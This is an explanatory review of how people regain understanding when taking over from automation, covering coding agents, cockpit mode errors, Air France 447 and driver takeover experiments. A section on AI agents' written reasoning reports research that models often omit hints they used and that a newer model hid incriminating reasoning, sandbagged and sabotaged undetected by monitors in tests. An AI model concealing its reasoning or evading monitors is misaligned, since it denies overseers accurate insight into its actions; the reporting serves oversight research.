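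Reviewing the agent's code was hard because the developers hadn't written it. One spent "quite a bit of time" working out where to change a font size. Another compared the code to somebody else's handwriting, which takes longer to read than one's own. If they asked the agent to fix a mistake, they had to review everything again, because it might have changed other parts of the program.

Many of the developers avoided the reading by treating the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done, taking passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimming the summary of changes. They also tended to trust the agent in areas they didn't know. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said of the code, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit."

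All of this evidence is self-reported. Nobody timed the developer with the font size or checked whether the Go feature had faults. Twelve of the 17 participants work for Microsoft, as did the researchers who ran the study. One of those researchers, Samir Passi, also co-wrote the position paper that relies on it, so the diagnosis is not independent of the larger of the two studies behind it.

The interviews also contain evidence on the other side, because these developers still made some decisions themselves. They drafted designs with the agent, broke the work into pieces small enough to test and sometimes wrote the crucial lines themselves. If making decisions keeps people in the loop, this should preserve a good part of their understanding. One developer reported reading and approving every line for serious work, because colleagues at meetings rely on someone knowing exactly how the code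 works. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that developers skipped live monitoring partly because the tasks were small and the agents finished quickly. They call for research on longer and more complex tasks, where a quick check at the end would show much less of what happened.

In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) watched four software engineers use an agent called Cline to write a short program, then tested what they knew about the task. The engineers' experience ranged from under a year to over ten. The program had to find the Excel file that contained a sheet named "dashboard" and copy data from it into a new workbook. The engineers answered questions as soon as the task ended, without being able to look back.

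None of the four engineers could correctly say how many functions (named blocks of code) the program contained, though two understood what the first one did. According to the observer's notes, all four engaged with the planning, and three closely read their exchange with Cline. Their attention seems to have faded once Cline started to write and run code. Two looked around the room, and a third made the remark that gave the paper its title. That third engineer later noticed that the output was inconsistent and had Cline correct it, while the others accepted a result that looked right.

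The answers about functions are more useful than the interviews because they are measurements, but they come from four people, with no comparison group. Engineers who had written the program by hand might also have forgotten how many functions it had, and it isn't obvious that they would need to know. A stronger test would be to break the finished program and compare how long its owners take to repair it with how long other people take to repair programs they wrote themselves.

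Mitchell and colleagues also draw on research outside programming, including an observational study of doctors who perform colonoscopies with AI assistance and an EEG study of people who write essays with it. These studies measured lasting skill and brain activity, not whether someone can follow a task that is still running, so they are relevant to the slower kind of fading that Casner and colleagues found in pilots.

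Mitchell and colleagues dispute the idea that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions, and that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. The difference between the two tools is real, but they argue for their conclusion rather than test it empirically. The developers in the interviews had already adapted by learning to get by with less understanding of the code, which is efficient as long as the plan is accurate and the tests are good.

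When an agent goes wrong halfway through a task, some developers don't try to take over at all. One told Dhanorkar and colleagues that correcting the agent doesn't work, so the only thing to do is stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. Starting again loses a programmer some time, but it wasn't possible for the second officer of the Crown Princess.

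## What the machine perceived, inferred and intended

Suppose the newcomer at the tank works out that the pipe has split and closes the inlet valve by hand, but doesn't understand how the controller works. The controller is still on, so when the level drops below 62 per cent, it opens the valve again.

To avoid this, he needs to know which gauge the controller was reading, what it had calculated from the reading and what it would do next. For a machine of this kind, "perceived", "inferred" and "intended" mean only these three things. He can't always find them out by looking at the tank. If there are two level gauges and the controller has rejected one as faulty, the panel may still show him the rejected gauge's reading.

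### Modes

A mode is a setting that changes how an automated system behaves, so the same input can have different effects. For example, the volume button on a phone adjusts the ringtone volume in one mode and the music volume in another, and people who press it without checking the mode sometimes silence the wrong one.

The same slip can be fatal in an aircraft. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe a cockpit where pilots use one display to enter either a rate or an angle of descent, and the mode determines how the computer reads the number. Endsley lists the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 at Strasbourg as a possible case. The crew may have commanded a descent of 3,300 feet a minute when they wanted a slope of 3.3°. At 140 knots, a 3.3° slope is a descent of only about 800 feet a minute.

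Early automatic systems changed mode only when a person told them to. A flight management system, the computer that can fly a programmed route from takeoff to landing, also changes mode by itself when the aircraft reaches a target or gets too close to a limit. Sometimes a pilot changes the mode by accident. In 1990, an A320 crashed short of the runway at Bangalore in a mode called open descent, in which the engines idle and the aircraft maintains its speed by descending. A pilot can trigger that mode by selecting a lower altitude while the aircraft is within 200 feet of the previously selected one. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot didn't realise he was that close, and so had no reason to expect a change. The crew discovered what had happened ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

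*Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* traces such problems to people misidentifying the current mode, failing to understand what it is doing, and struggling to predict what it will do. These difficulties correspond closely to Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, applied to the machine instead of the world around it. Earl Wiener, who studied cockpit automation, said that pilots of highly automated aircraft most often ask about the automation's current action, the reason for it and its next step.

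### Pilots surprised by cockpit automation

Sarter and Woods surveyed pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 for one airline. Of the 135 who replied, two-thirds agreed that the automation still sometimes surprised them, and 45 per cent agreed that the flight management system had modes or features they didn't understand. But only 15 per cent of the pilots who received the questionnaire returned it, and those who had had trouble with the automation may have been more likely to reply.

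In one reported incident, an aircraft flew level past the point where it should have begun its descent, and its speed fell from 280 knots to 190. The crew eventually realized that nobody had changed the cruising altitude in the computer after air traffic control told them to level off at 29,000 feet instead of 31,000. When they started down, the computer descended at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its planned path. The crew had no trouble reading their altitude or speed, but they had lost track of the cruising altitude that a pilot had typed in and the computer was still using.

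Sarter and Woods then built a one-hour simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco around the kinds of trouble pilots had reported. Twenty airline pilots flew it one at a time. Fourteen averaged about 1,000 hours on the aircraft, and six were finishing their training on it. An instructor played the second pilot and air traffic control, while an observer introduced faults, noted what each pilot did and asked questions in quiet moments.

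Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had difficulty with routine jobs such as changing the route, but the group did much worse in unusual situations. Just before takeoff, the researchers asked the pilots how they would abandon the takeoff at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. The autothrottle sets engine power, and below 64 knots it pushes the levers forward again after a pilot pulls them back, much as the tank's controller reopened the valve. The pilot therefore has to disconnect it. Sixteen pilots left this step out. One of the four who included it thought it was just standard procedure and didn't know what would happen without it.

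Later in the flight, the radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway failed. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking straight at the display where the indications had disappeared. Only about half could say what the aircraft would do without the signal. Seven pilots did not know how to leave the automatic approach mode, which they would have to do at once if a controller told them to turn away from another aircraft.

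Some pilots could explain the takeoff logic but hadn't applied it when they needed to, a problem known as inert knowledge. Others had never discovered the gap in their knowledge. "I never knew that I did not know this," one said afterwards.

This is good evidence that experienced pilots have gaps in their knowledge of the machine, but weaker evidence about takeovers. The pilots described the abandoned takeoff instead of carrying it out, and nobody measured how long they took to detect the lost signal. Two of them said they would hold the throttles back by hand just in case, which might have worked.

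Newer automation didn't remove the problem. Sarter and Woods (2000), in *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, still found mode errors and surprises in a full-mission simulation of the A320. Pilots also seemed to have more opportunities to step in late or not at all, possibly because the aircraft did more by itself. Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, asked 202 airline pilots to explain five events in which the automation did something unexpected. How well the pilots understood the automation depended on the event, with the share who gave a complete and correct explanation ranging from 19 to 86 per cent.

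### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. The BEA, the French authority that investigates air accidents, reconstructed the flight from its recorders. The times and readings below come from its *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

The A330 measures its airspeed with three pitot probes, tubes that face into the airflow. At 02:10:05, the speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes.

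The flight control computers normally use the middle of the three speed readings. If one differs too much from the others, they drop it and average the remaining two. If those two then differ too much, they reject both. For example, with readings of 275, 274 and 60 knots, the computers would drop the 60 and average the other two. If the 274 then fell to 150, they would reject both remaining readings, including the correct 275, because comparing two readings doesn't show which is wrong. They also stop relying on the speed if the value they are using falls by more than 30 knots in one second.

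In either case, they switch from normal law to alternate law. A control law is the set of rules the computers use to turn the pilot's stick movements into movements of the aircraft's control surfaces, so a change of law is a change of mode. In normal law, the computers limit the angle of attack, the angle at which air meets the wing. If that angle grows too large, the wing stalls, losing much of its lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. In alternate law the limit is gone, and a pilot who pulls back too far can stall the aircraft.

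| Time | What the systems registered | What they concluded | What they did or displayed | What the crew was told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 02:10:05 | Left-hand airspeed drops from about 275 to 60 knots | The speeds are unreliable | Autopilot and automatic thrust switch off; normal law gives way to alternate law | The autopilot and automatic thrust are off and alternate law applies; two brief stall warnings |
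| 02:10:36 | Left-hand airspeed of 223 knots; standby speed still wrong | The left-hand speed is valid again | Left-hand display shows 223 knots | Two speeds that disagree |
| 02:10:51 | Angle of attack of about 6° and rising | The aircraft is close to a stall | Stall warning starts; the adjustable tailplane begins to move from 3° to 13° nose-up | A stall warning that sounds for 54 seconds |
| About 02:11:06 | Three airspeeds of about 185 knots | All three speeds are valid | Correct speeds on all displays | The correct speed, with the stall warning still sounding |
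| About 02:11:45 | Angle of attack above 40°; speed readings unusable | The speeds are invalid | Stall warning stops | No valid speed and no stall warning, although the stall continues |
| After about 02:12:17 | Angle of attack falls as the pilot lowers the nose | The speeds are valid again | Stall warning restarts | A stall warning just after the pilot has done the right thing |
| 02:14:17 | Fast descent towards the sea | The surface is close | Ground proximity warning sounds | "Sink rate", then "pull up" |

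The messages at the first stage showed the crew what had switched off. The crew had to work out the common cause, which was that the computers were rejecting the speed readings as unreliable. The copilot in the left-hand seat did so within 11 seconds, saying "we've lost the speeds". He then read out the messages on the screen in what the BEA calls a disorganised manner.

His colleague on the right, who was flying, had already begun to pull the nose up, and it reached 11° within about ten seconds. The left-hand copilot saw that they were climbing and asked him several times to descend. He lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing, and when the stall warning returned he applied full thrust and pulled back again. The aircraft peaked at about 38,000 feet, 3,000 feet above its cruising altitude, with an angle of attack of 16°.

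The stall warning worked only when the computers accepted certain measurements as valid. It later stopped because those measurements became unusable once the aircraft was falling with its nose up. When the pilot lowered the nose, the measurements became valid again and the warning returned. A pilot who didn't know this rule could take the silence to mean that the aircraft was safe, and the warning's return to mean that lowering the nose had been a mistake. Nobody knows whether the copilots thought this.

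The guidance bars on the main display, which show a pilot which way to steer, were also misleading. They disappear when the computers lack two valid speeds, and they return automatically once two have been valid for about a second. They then show how to hold a heading and a vertical speed, not how to return to the original altitude. The procedure in the airline's manual was to switch the bars off if the crew chose not to follow them, but this crew left them on.

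### The captain's return

The captain had left the cockpit to rest at about 02:02, after listening to the two copilots brief each other on the turbulence ahead, a failed attempt to log on with air traffic control in Dakar, and the warm air that kept the aircraft from climbing much higher.

He came back at about 02:11:42, and the aircraft hit the sea 2 minutes and 46 seconds later. When he arrived, it was at 35,000 feet, falling at about 10,000 feet a minute and rolling by as much as 40° to the right, with its nose still up and its engines close to full power. Within seconds, the stall warning and all valid speed indications stopped.

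The captain had missed only 97 seconds, but the events in that time explained the situation: the nose had gone up, the aircraft had climbed and slowed, and the stall warning had sounded for most of a minute. The copilots could have told him this in one sentence if they had put it together themselves. Instead, on the cockpit recording, they tell him that they have lost control of the aircraft and don't understand anything. At 02:12:02, one said, "I have no more displays," and the other said they had no valid indications.

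In those minutes he needed someone to pick out four or five facts from the previous minute and a half, or enough time to infer them from what he could see. A flight recorder's full contents would hardly have helped him. An aircraft falling at 10,000 feet a minute with its nose up and its engines near full power has almost always stalled, but a person who has just walked in also has to consider that the instruments may be faulty.

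### How much of the accident understanding explains

The copilot's handling of the aircraft explains the first minute better than a lack of understanding does. He pulled the nose up before anyone could have worked out what was wrong. He didn't need to know, because an aircraft in steady cruise will keep flying if the pilot leaves its attitude and thrust roughly where they were, and the left-hand speed was wrong for only 29 seconds. He also knew climbing was a bad idea, because ten minutes earlier he had told the others they couldn't climb much. His colleague's instructions to descend were correct but didn't solve the problem. An instruction gives a pilot less than an explanation would, but this still suggests that skill, or the shock of the alarm, was the limit at that point.

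All three pilots had practised for unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the 2008–2009 training season, but the BEA lists their failure to connect the lost speeds with the appropriate procedure among the events that led to the accident. The training records in its report show high-altitude exercises for the captain, including a simulator stall at 33,000 feet about two decades earlier, but none for either copilot.

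From about 02:11:06, a lack of understanding explains the crew's actions better than a lack of data. For more than half a minute, all three speed readings were correct, the stall warning was sounding, and the crew had nearly 38,000 feet in which to recover. They needed to lower the nose and keep it down, which isn't a delicate manoeuvre. The BEA's account ends with the crew failing to diagnose the stall and therefore taking none of the actions that could have led to a recovery. A sceptic could argue that they didn't notice the warning, since people under severe stress may not hear an alarm. We can't tell from a recording whether they didn't hear it or didn't believe it.

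Missing data also played a part, because the cockpit had no direct display of the angle of attack. The crew could in principle have worked it out from other readings. When the last values were recorded, the aircraft was moving forward at 107 knots and falling at 10,912 feet a minute (about 108 knots). Its path therefore sloped down at about 45° while its nose pointed 16° up, so the air was meeting the wing at roughly 61°, ignoring the wind. No pilot would do this calculation in a falling aircraft, but a dial would have let the crew read the angle directly.

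But the dial might not have saved them. The stall warning had already given them much the same information for 54 seconds. A dial that used the same measurements and rejected them by the same rule would also have gone blank for part of the descent.

The accident is therefore mixed evidence for the claim that understanding is the limit. Poor understanding accounts well for the failure to recover, but not for how the aircraft came to stall. The copilots were also in their seats throughout, so their case shows how a crew can misread events it has watched from the start. The captain is closer to the newcomer in the claim, but he ran out of time. He might have been too late even with a perfect briefing, because by the time he returned, the angle of attack was above 40° and the tailplane was set 13° nose-up, both of which would have made recovery harder.

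### The written reasoning of AI agents

The A330's designers can state exactly when its computers will reject an airspeed reading. Nobody can state the equivalent rules for an AI agent, because its developers train the underlying model instead of writing its rules by hand. But unlike an aircraft's flight computers, many agents write out their reasoning as they work, in a text called a chain of thought.

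Suppose an agent is moving customer records to a new database and stops with an error at 3 a.m. Its last note reads, "The backup is complete, so I can delete the old tables." From this note, the developer on call learns what the agent was about to do and why, but not how it concluded that the backup was complete. She finds in the list of commands that the agent had read a status file from the day before.

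She can catch an omission like that by checking. A bigger problem would be a chain of thought that left out what determined the agent's action. Researchers can test for this by adding a hint to a question and seeing whether a model that uses the hint also mentions it. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic ran this test on two reasoning models. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Both models are now old, and on a short question a model can use a hint without writing anything about it. On a task with hundreds of steps, a model may write down more of its reasoning.

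The most recent evidence concerns GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that an observer is less able to tell from its reasoning what it is doing. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. In tests that pushed it to avoid detection, OpenAI's monitors failed to spot it deliberately underperforming and missed some acts of sabotage. OpenAI calls the drop in monitorability a "substantial decrease" in the model's system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

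OpenAI notes that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. The developer with the half-moved database is in a different position, since nobody has told her agent to hide anything. The tests also didn't measure how quickly a person could pick up a task from the text. But they show that a model's written reasoning can leave out what matters most about its behaviour, and that this problem grew from one model to the next.

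OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. This is reassuring if the flags were based on the model's actions. If some came from monitors that read its reasoning, the count could also be lower because the reasoning text revealed less.

Fortune (2026) reports that some safety experts are alarmed by Astra's use of looped Transformers, a design in which the model passes its calculations through the same layers several times so that it can do more work before it writes anything. They are more worried about what comes after Astra, because they fear that other companies will take the design further, until people can't read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki,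 to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning monitorable.

There is still a good case for reading a model's chain of thought. A 2025 paper that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers co-wrote called it a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor agents, Gizmodo reports. OpenAI has also said that monitoring it helped its researchers reduce misbehaviour. On harder tasks, a model often relies on the text, writing down intermediate results and using them later. OpenAI thinks the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning.

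Without the agent's written reasoning, someone taking over would have to guess its purpose from its commands alone. The reasoning gives her a possible explanation within seconds, which is more than the captain of Air France 447 got from his colleagues. She can then check that explanation against the commands and their results, which the trace contains whether or not the reasoning includes them. In the database case, she would open the status file before anyone deletes the old tables.

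## How long people take to regain understanding

The captain of Air France 447 had less than three minutes to understand the situation after he returned to the cockpit, and nobody can rerun the event with more time to find out how long he would have needed. Researchers can run similar tests with drivers in simulators. The simulated car drives itself while the person at the wheel does something else, and then it sounds a takeover request, the signal for the driver to take control. Because researchers can repeat this with different people and warning times, they have timed takeovers more closely in cars than anywhere else.

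### Eyes, hands and the first manoeuvre

In *Take over!*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) put 32 BMW employees in a simulated car that steered, braked and overtook by itself on a three-lane motorway at 120 km/h. The researchers told them that the system was flawless and didn't need monitoring, and gave them a visual search task on a screen. After about 15 minutes, the vehicle ahead swerved into the middle lane, revealing a crash in the driver's own lane. The takeover request sounded at that moment, when half the drivers were five seconds from the crash and the other half were seven seconds from it. They could brake or move into the middle lane, which the researchers had kept clear.

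On average, the drivers looked up after about 0.5 seconds, had their hands on the wheel after 1.5 seconds and looked in a mirror after about 3 seconds. Those given five seconds' warning began to brake deliberately after 2.1 seconds and to steer after 2.3 seconds, while those given seven seconds' warning did so after 3.1 and 3.7 seconds.

A second group, who drove the same route by hand, reacted in about half the time and far more smoothly. With five seconds available, peak acceleration averaged 2.9 m/s² for manual drivers and 6.8 m/s² for drivers returning from automation. With seven seconds, the averages were 1.8 and 5.7 m/s².

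Drivers who took over from automation with seven seconds' warning had slightly more time left when they acted than manual drivers with five seconds' warning, but their peak acceleration was still about twice as high. Lost time therefore doesn't fully explain the rougher driving. They may have made worse choices because they knew less about the traffic, or they may have lost their feel for the controls. The comparison also involved only 13 people in one group and five in the other.

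Drivers with more time usually take over more slowly. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined mean takeover times from 129 studies. Drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment, and when the request included a sound or vibration. They took longer if they had been holding a device or doing a visual task. Age made no consistent difference. Without time pressure, drivers take a median of 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer, according to a review that Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues cite in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*. Takeover time is therefore a poor measure of how long drivers need, because it depends partly on how much time they think they have.

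Averages also hide the drivers most likely to crash. In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) warn that individuals could take much longer than the mean times in the meta-analysis, which they both worked on, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. They add that the meta-analysis covered how long drivers took, not how well they drove. Liang (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, nevertheless credits it with showing that longer warnings improve performance. Single experiments are better evidence of that effect. In one by Mok and colleagues, few drivers given two seconds' warning got through a hazard safely, while those given five or eight seconds did considerably better.

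### Where the other cars are, and how fast they are going

A driver can grip the wheel without knowing anything about the traffic. In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) therefore tested what people know after watching traffic for a given time, with no driving involved. Their 34 participants, aged 20 to 31 and all from an engineering university, watched 24 animated clips of a three-lane motorway, seen from the driver's seat of a car travelling at about 100 km/h. The clips lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds and showed four or six other cars. After each clip, the screen went black and the participants marked on a plan of the road where each car had last been and whether it was slower than, faster than or the same speed as their own.

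People shown clips of traffic needed only about 3 seconds to learn which lanes the cars were in. They got better at counting the cars until about 7 seconds, and at placing them until about 12 seconds. They were still getting better at judging relative speeds between 12 and 20 seconds, the length of the longest clip.

The researchers also made two versions of each scene, with the same ending but different lengths, and showed each version to a different half of the group. People who saw the longer version gave better answers about speed in 23 of the 24 scenes, so easier traffic in the long clips can't explain the improvement.

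People take longer to judge a car's speed than its position because they can locate the car at a glance but then have to keep watching it to see how fast it is moving. The eye-tracking data fit this explanation. Between two and four seconds into a clip, participants divided their gaze about equally between the road and the mirrors. After seven seconds they mostly watched the road and switched to the mirrors less often.

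Drivers would probably recognise a dangerous car in less than twenty seconds. The other cars' speeds in the clips differed from the participant's own by at most 9 km/h, and a car approaching 40 km/h faster would be obvious sooner. But the task was otherwise easy, because no car changed lane or speed, and the participants had no other task to interrupt and knew what they would be asked. Lu and colleagues think real drivers may need longer for reasons like these. They don't recommend a single warning time, because the time needed depends heavily on the traffic.

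The participants were poor judges of their own readiness. Those who felt short of time did not score significantly worse than the rest. In a pilot study, seven people watched similar scenes and pressed a key when they would have felt safe taking control. Twelve seconds was generally enough, but the shortest time was three seconds. At that point, most people in the main experiment would still have been working out how many cars there were.

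### A formula for growing awareness

Lu, Happee and de Winter (2017), in *Modelling the dynamics of driver situation awareness in automated driving*, describe awareness as a quantity that grows quickly at first and then levels off:

S(t) = A · r · (1 − e^(−B · r · (t − t₁))), with r = E_max / E_required

S is the driver's awareness at time t, and t₁ is the moment of the warning. E_max is the greatest visual effort the driver can make, and E_required is the effort needed to take in everything necessary. A and B are constants fitted to data.

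At the moment of the warning, the expression in the outer brackets is zero, so the driver starts with no awareness. As time passes, S approaches its ceiling, A · r. Heavier traffic reduces r, which appears twice in the formula, so awareness has a lower ceiling and approaches it more slowly. If the traffic demands twice as much effort, the driver ends up half as aware and takes twice as long to get halfway to the lower ceiling.

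The researchers compared this with the clip experiment, using the error in the number of cars people placed. Their fitted curves are:

- six cars: error = 0.1475 · e^(−0.3280t) + 0.0721
- four cars: error = 0.2611 · e^(−0.8235t) + 0.0181

With six cars, the error falls from about 18 per cent after one second to 9 per cent after seven, and never drops below 7 per cent. With four cars, it falls from 13 per cent to 2 per cent. More time can remove only part of the error, and that part halves every 2.1 seconds with six cars and every 0.8 seconds with four.

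The curves fit well, but this is a weak test of the formula because each curve has three adjustable numbers and only six clip lengths to match. The researchers also fitted the curves separately, so they didn't test whether a single ratio controls both the ceiling and the speed of the climb. In their figures, going from four cars to six reduces the speed of the climb by 60 per cent and the total improvement by 44 per cent, whereas the formula predicts equal reductions. They tested the formula only on the number of cars, which people learned quickly. The data on car speeds hadn't levelled off by 20 seconds, so they give little idea of where a ceiling would be.

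A more basic problem with using such a curve for understanding is that it treats awareness as an amount that only grows. A newcomer who mistakes a leak for a transfer can keep learning about the tank and still plan the wrong action.

### Hazards that have not appeared yet

Counting cars is mostly level 1 of situation awareness. Anticipating a hazard is closer to understanding, because the driver has to work out what could happen next. For example, a driver who checks the edge of a van parked beside a crossing has probably realised that it might hide a pedestrian, even if nobody steps out.

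In *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, Samuel and colleagues (2016) used eye movements to measure how long drivers take to regain understanding of the road. Drivers in a simulator worked on a task inside the car for more than a minute without looking at the road while the car drove itself, then had to take control 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before reaching a hidden hazard. Those who drove by hand throughout detected nearly 40 per cent more hazards than the four-second group. Drivers returning from automation needed at least eight seconds to anticipate hazards as well as those who drove by hand.

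In another simulator experiment, drivers played a game on a tablet until a takeover request sounded four or six seconds before they had to drive. Those with four seconds looked at 29 per cent of the hidden hazards, and those with six looked at 47 per cent. The experiment had no group that drove by hand throughout, so it doesn't show how many hazards a driver in control would have looked at.

These two experiments are the best evidence from driving that understanding is the limit. Four seconds is more than enough to look up and take the wheel, but the drivers still missed hazards that they would have found with more time. However, they may have missed them because they hadn't finished looking around, rather than because they hadn't understood the situation. Eye movements can't distinguish these explanations, because a driver who hasn't yet looked at the van and one who sees no reason to look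 produce the same data.

Drivers who watch the road while supervising an automated car can also react late. In *Is drivers' situation awareness influenced by a highly automated driving scenario?* (2009), Merat and Jamson asked 39 people to drive one stretch of road and to supervise an automated car on another. At some junctions the car ahead braked hard, always after a clue such as a traffic light turning amber. People braked 0.4 seconds after the car ahead when driving and 1.9 seconds after it when supervising.

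This fits the earlier suggestion that watching without making decisions leaves people partly out of the loop. But supervisors had their feet off the pedals, and the researchers had told them an alarm would sound if the automation couldn't cope. The supervisors may have used some of the extra 1.5 seconds to move a foot, and some to wait, reasonably, for the alarm.

### Steady steering

Drivers take even longer to settle into controlling the car. In *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues analysed the first minute after 37 drivers took control in a simulator. The automation switched off either after a fixed six minutes or when the driver had looked away from the road for 10 seconds. In both cases, the drivers made few steering corrections for about 10 seconds, then made many, and steered steadily only after 35 to 40 seconds. If they had been looking away when the automation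 switched off, their gaze was also erratic for up to 40 seconds.

The drivers faced no emergency in that minute, so they had little reason to hurry. Steady steering also depends on manual skill, not just understanding. The 40 seconds are therefore an estimate of how long drivers take to settle into steady steering, and someone who had to avoid a crash might settle much sooner.

| What the driver has regained | Time | Measured from | Source |
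|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes off the other task | 0.5 s | Takeover request | Gold and colleagues |
| Hands on the wheel | 1.5 s | Takeover request | Gold and colleagues |
| Deliberate braking | 2.1–3.1 s | Takeover request | Gold and colleagues |
| First look in a mirror | About 3 s | Takeover request | Gold and colleagues |
| Number of nearby cars | About 7 s | Start of clip | Lu and colleagues |
| Anticipation of hidden hazards | At least 8 s | Signal to resume control | Samuel and colleagues |
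| Positions of nearby cars | About 12 s | Start of clip | Lu and colleagues |
| Relative speeds of nearby cars | 20 s or more | Start of clip | Lu and colleagues |
| Steady steering | 35–40 s | Automation off | Merat and colleagues |

The rows come from different people on different roads, so they don't describe a single takeover. They also overlap in time, since drivers start to brake within about three seconds and keep learning about the traffic as they brake.

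### A takeover that is on time and still dangerous

Suppose a driver travelling at 120 km/h gets seven seconds' warning of a crash ahead in her lane, and reacts at the average times that Gold and colleagues measured. Her hands are on the wheel after 1.5 seconds. At 3 seconds, she glances in the mirror and sees a car 40 metres behind her in the middle lane. At 3.65 seconds, she steers towards that lane, with 3.35 seconds and about 112 metres to spare.

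But the car behind is travelling at 156 km/h and gains ten metres on her every second. If the lane change takes three seconds, the gap will be under four metres by the end unless the other driver brakes. At 120 km/h, the car would have looked exactly the same in the mirror, and the lane change would have been safe. She needed a second look to tell the difference. Someone who had been driving all along might have noticed the car ten seconds earlier, when it was 140 metres back, and known it was approaching fast.

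Her lack of understanding limited her only because she chose to swerve. At 3.1 seconds she had 130 metres left, and by braking firmly, at 8 m/s², she could have stopped in about 70. She could have done that without knowing anything about the middle lane, although a car close behind in her own lane would have been a danger. A rear radar display showing how fast the other car was approaching would also have solved the problem, so one well-chosen reading can sometimes replace several seconds of watching.

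The drivers in the BMW simulator took a similar risk. Only a minority looked over their shoulder to check their blind spot, and Gold and colleagues think accidents could have happened in both warning groups if another car had been there. Three drivers in the five-second group stopped when they didn't need to or swerved onto the hard shoulder.

### When being out of the loop made little difference

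*Coming Back into the Loop* (Louw, Markkula and colleagues, 2017) provides some of the strongest evidence against the claim. The researchers divided 75 drivers into five groups and varied how much of the road each group could see while the car drove itself. Some had a clear view, while for others thick grey fog covered the whole screen for 100 seconds. The fog then vanished, and a signal prompted the drivers to check the road. In the critical events, the car ahead braked hard three seconds later, and a driver who did nothing for another three seconds would hit it.

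Drivers with a clear view and no other task switched off the automation after an average of 3.7 seconds, compared with 4.5 for those who had sat in thick fog with nothing to do. But all five groups began to brake or swerve roughly five seconds after the fog lifted. A slow takeover didn't predict a collision. Drivers collided in 16 of the 124 cases analysed, and in all 16 they started to act less than about 3.3 seconds from impact at their current closing speed. These collisions all happened in the first of the two emergencies, and the drivers only braked, although steering could still have avoided the car.

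A long spell without any view of the road doesn't seem to have delayed the response that mattered in this kind of emergency, probably because a braking car directly ahead is easy to understand and nothing that happened in the fog affected how drivers should respond to it. The drivers also had three seconds to look around before the car braked. With 15 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small delay, but it shows no sign of one large enough to explain the collisions.

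In a later experiment, also called *Take over!*, 32 participants watched traffic clips of 1 to 20 seconds, some with a stationary car in their lane. They decided whether to do nothing, brake, or swerve left or right, and then rebuilt the scene as seen from above. The correlation between how accurately they rebuilt it and how well they decided was likewise only low to moderate. A person can rightly brake for a stationary car without knowing how many other cars are nearby.

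### What simulators, clips and memory tests miss

These experiments may underestimate how long a takeover takes on a real road. Participants know that researchers are watching and that something is likely to happen, and some take over several times within an hour, whereas a driver on a motorway might not have had to for months. But a crash in a simulator doesn't hurt anyone, so participants may be less anxious to avoid it and react more slowly than they would in their own car.

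People watching clips also can't turn their heads to look around, and they don't have to steer while working out what is going on. Lu and colleagues cite conflicting evidence about the effect of not steering. In one experiment, people remembered hazardous cars better when they controlled the car than when they were passengers. In another, people who were driving detected hazards more slowly than people who only watched a video.

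Rebuilding a scene from memory creates a different problem, because people can forget the cars while placing them. The researchers excluded two people who had used their hands and fingers to keep track, which suggests that memory was a large part of the difficulty. Drivers don't have to remember the scene this way, because they can still look at the road.

The scoring also penalizes participants as much for misplacing a car that is falling harmlessly behind as for misplacing one that is about to hit them. The psychologist Leo Gugerty had found that when there are many cars, people remember the most hazardous ones best. Drivers may therefore know enough to act safely well before their overall score stops improving.

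### Slower work

Outside driving, recovery has been measured best in people who return to their own work after an interruption. Altmann and Trafton (2007), in *Timecourse of recovery from task interruption*, had 375 students play a complex war game and interrupted them 13,377 times in all. Each interruption replaced the game for 30 to 45 seconds with a simulated radar screen, where the students had to classify icons. The game then returned exactly as they had left it. Their first response was the slowest, and they were back to their normal pace after about ten responses, or 15 seconds. Each interruption delayed them by a total of 4 to 5 seconds, not counting the interruption itself.

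Altmann and Trafton explain this by assuming that each part of a plan a person remembers makes the next part easier to recall. In their model, the time taken for response number p after the interruption is:

RT(p) = F · e^(1 − (1 + a + a² + … + a^(p−1)))

F is the time for the first response, and a is the strength of the link between neighbouring parts of the plan. In the second of three 20-minute sessions, F averaged 3.97 seconds and a averaged 0.504. With these values, the first response takes 4.0 seconds, the second 2.4, the third 1.9 and the tenth 1.4. The improvement slows because each further memory helps less than the one before. Four extra seconds of warning before the interruption shortened the first response by only about one second.

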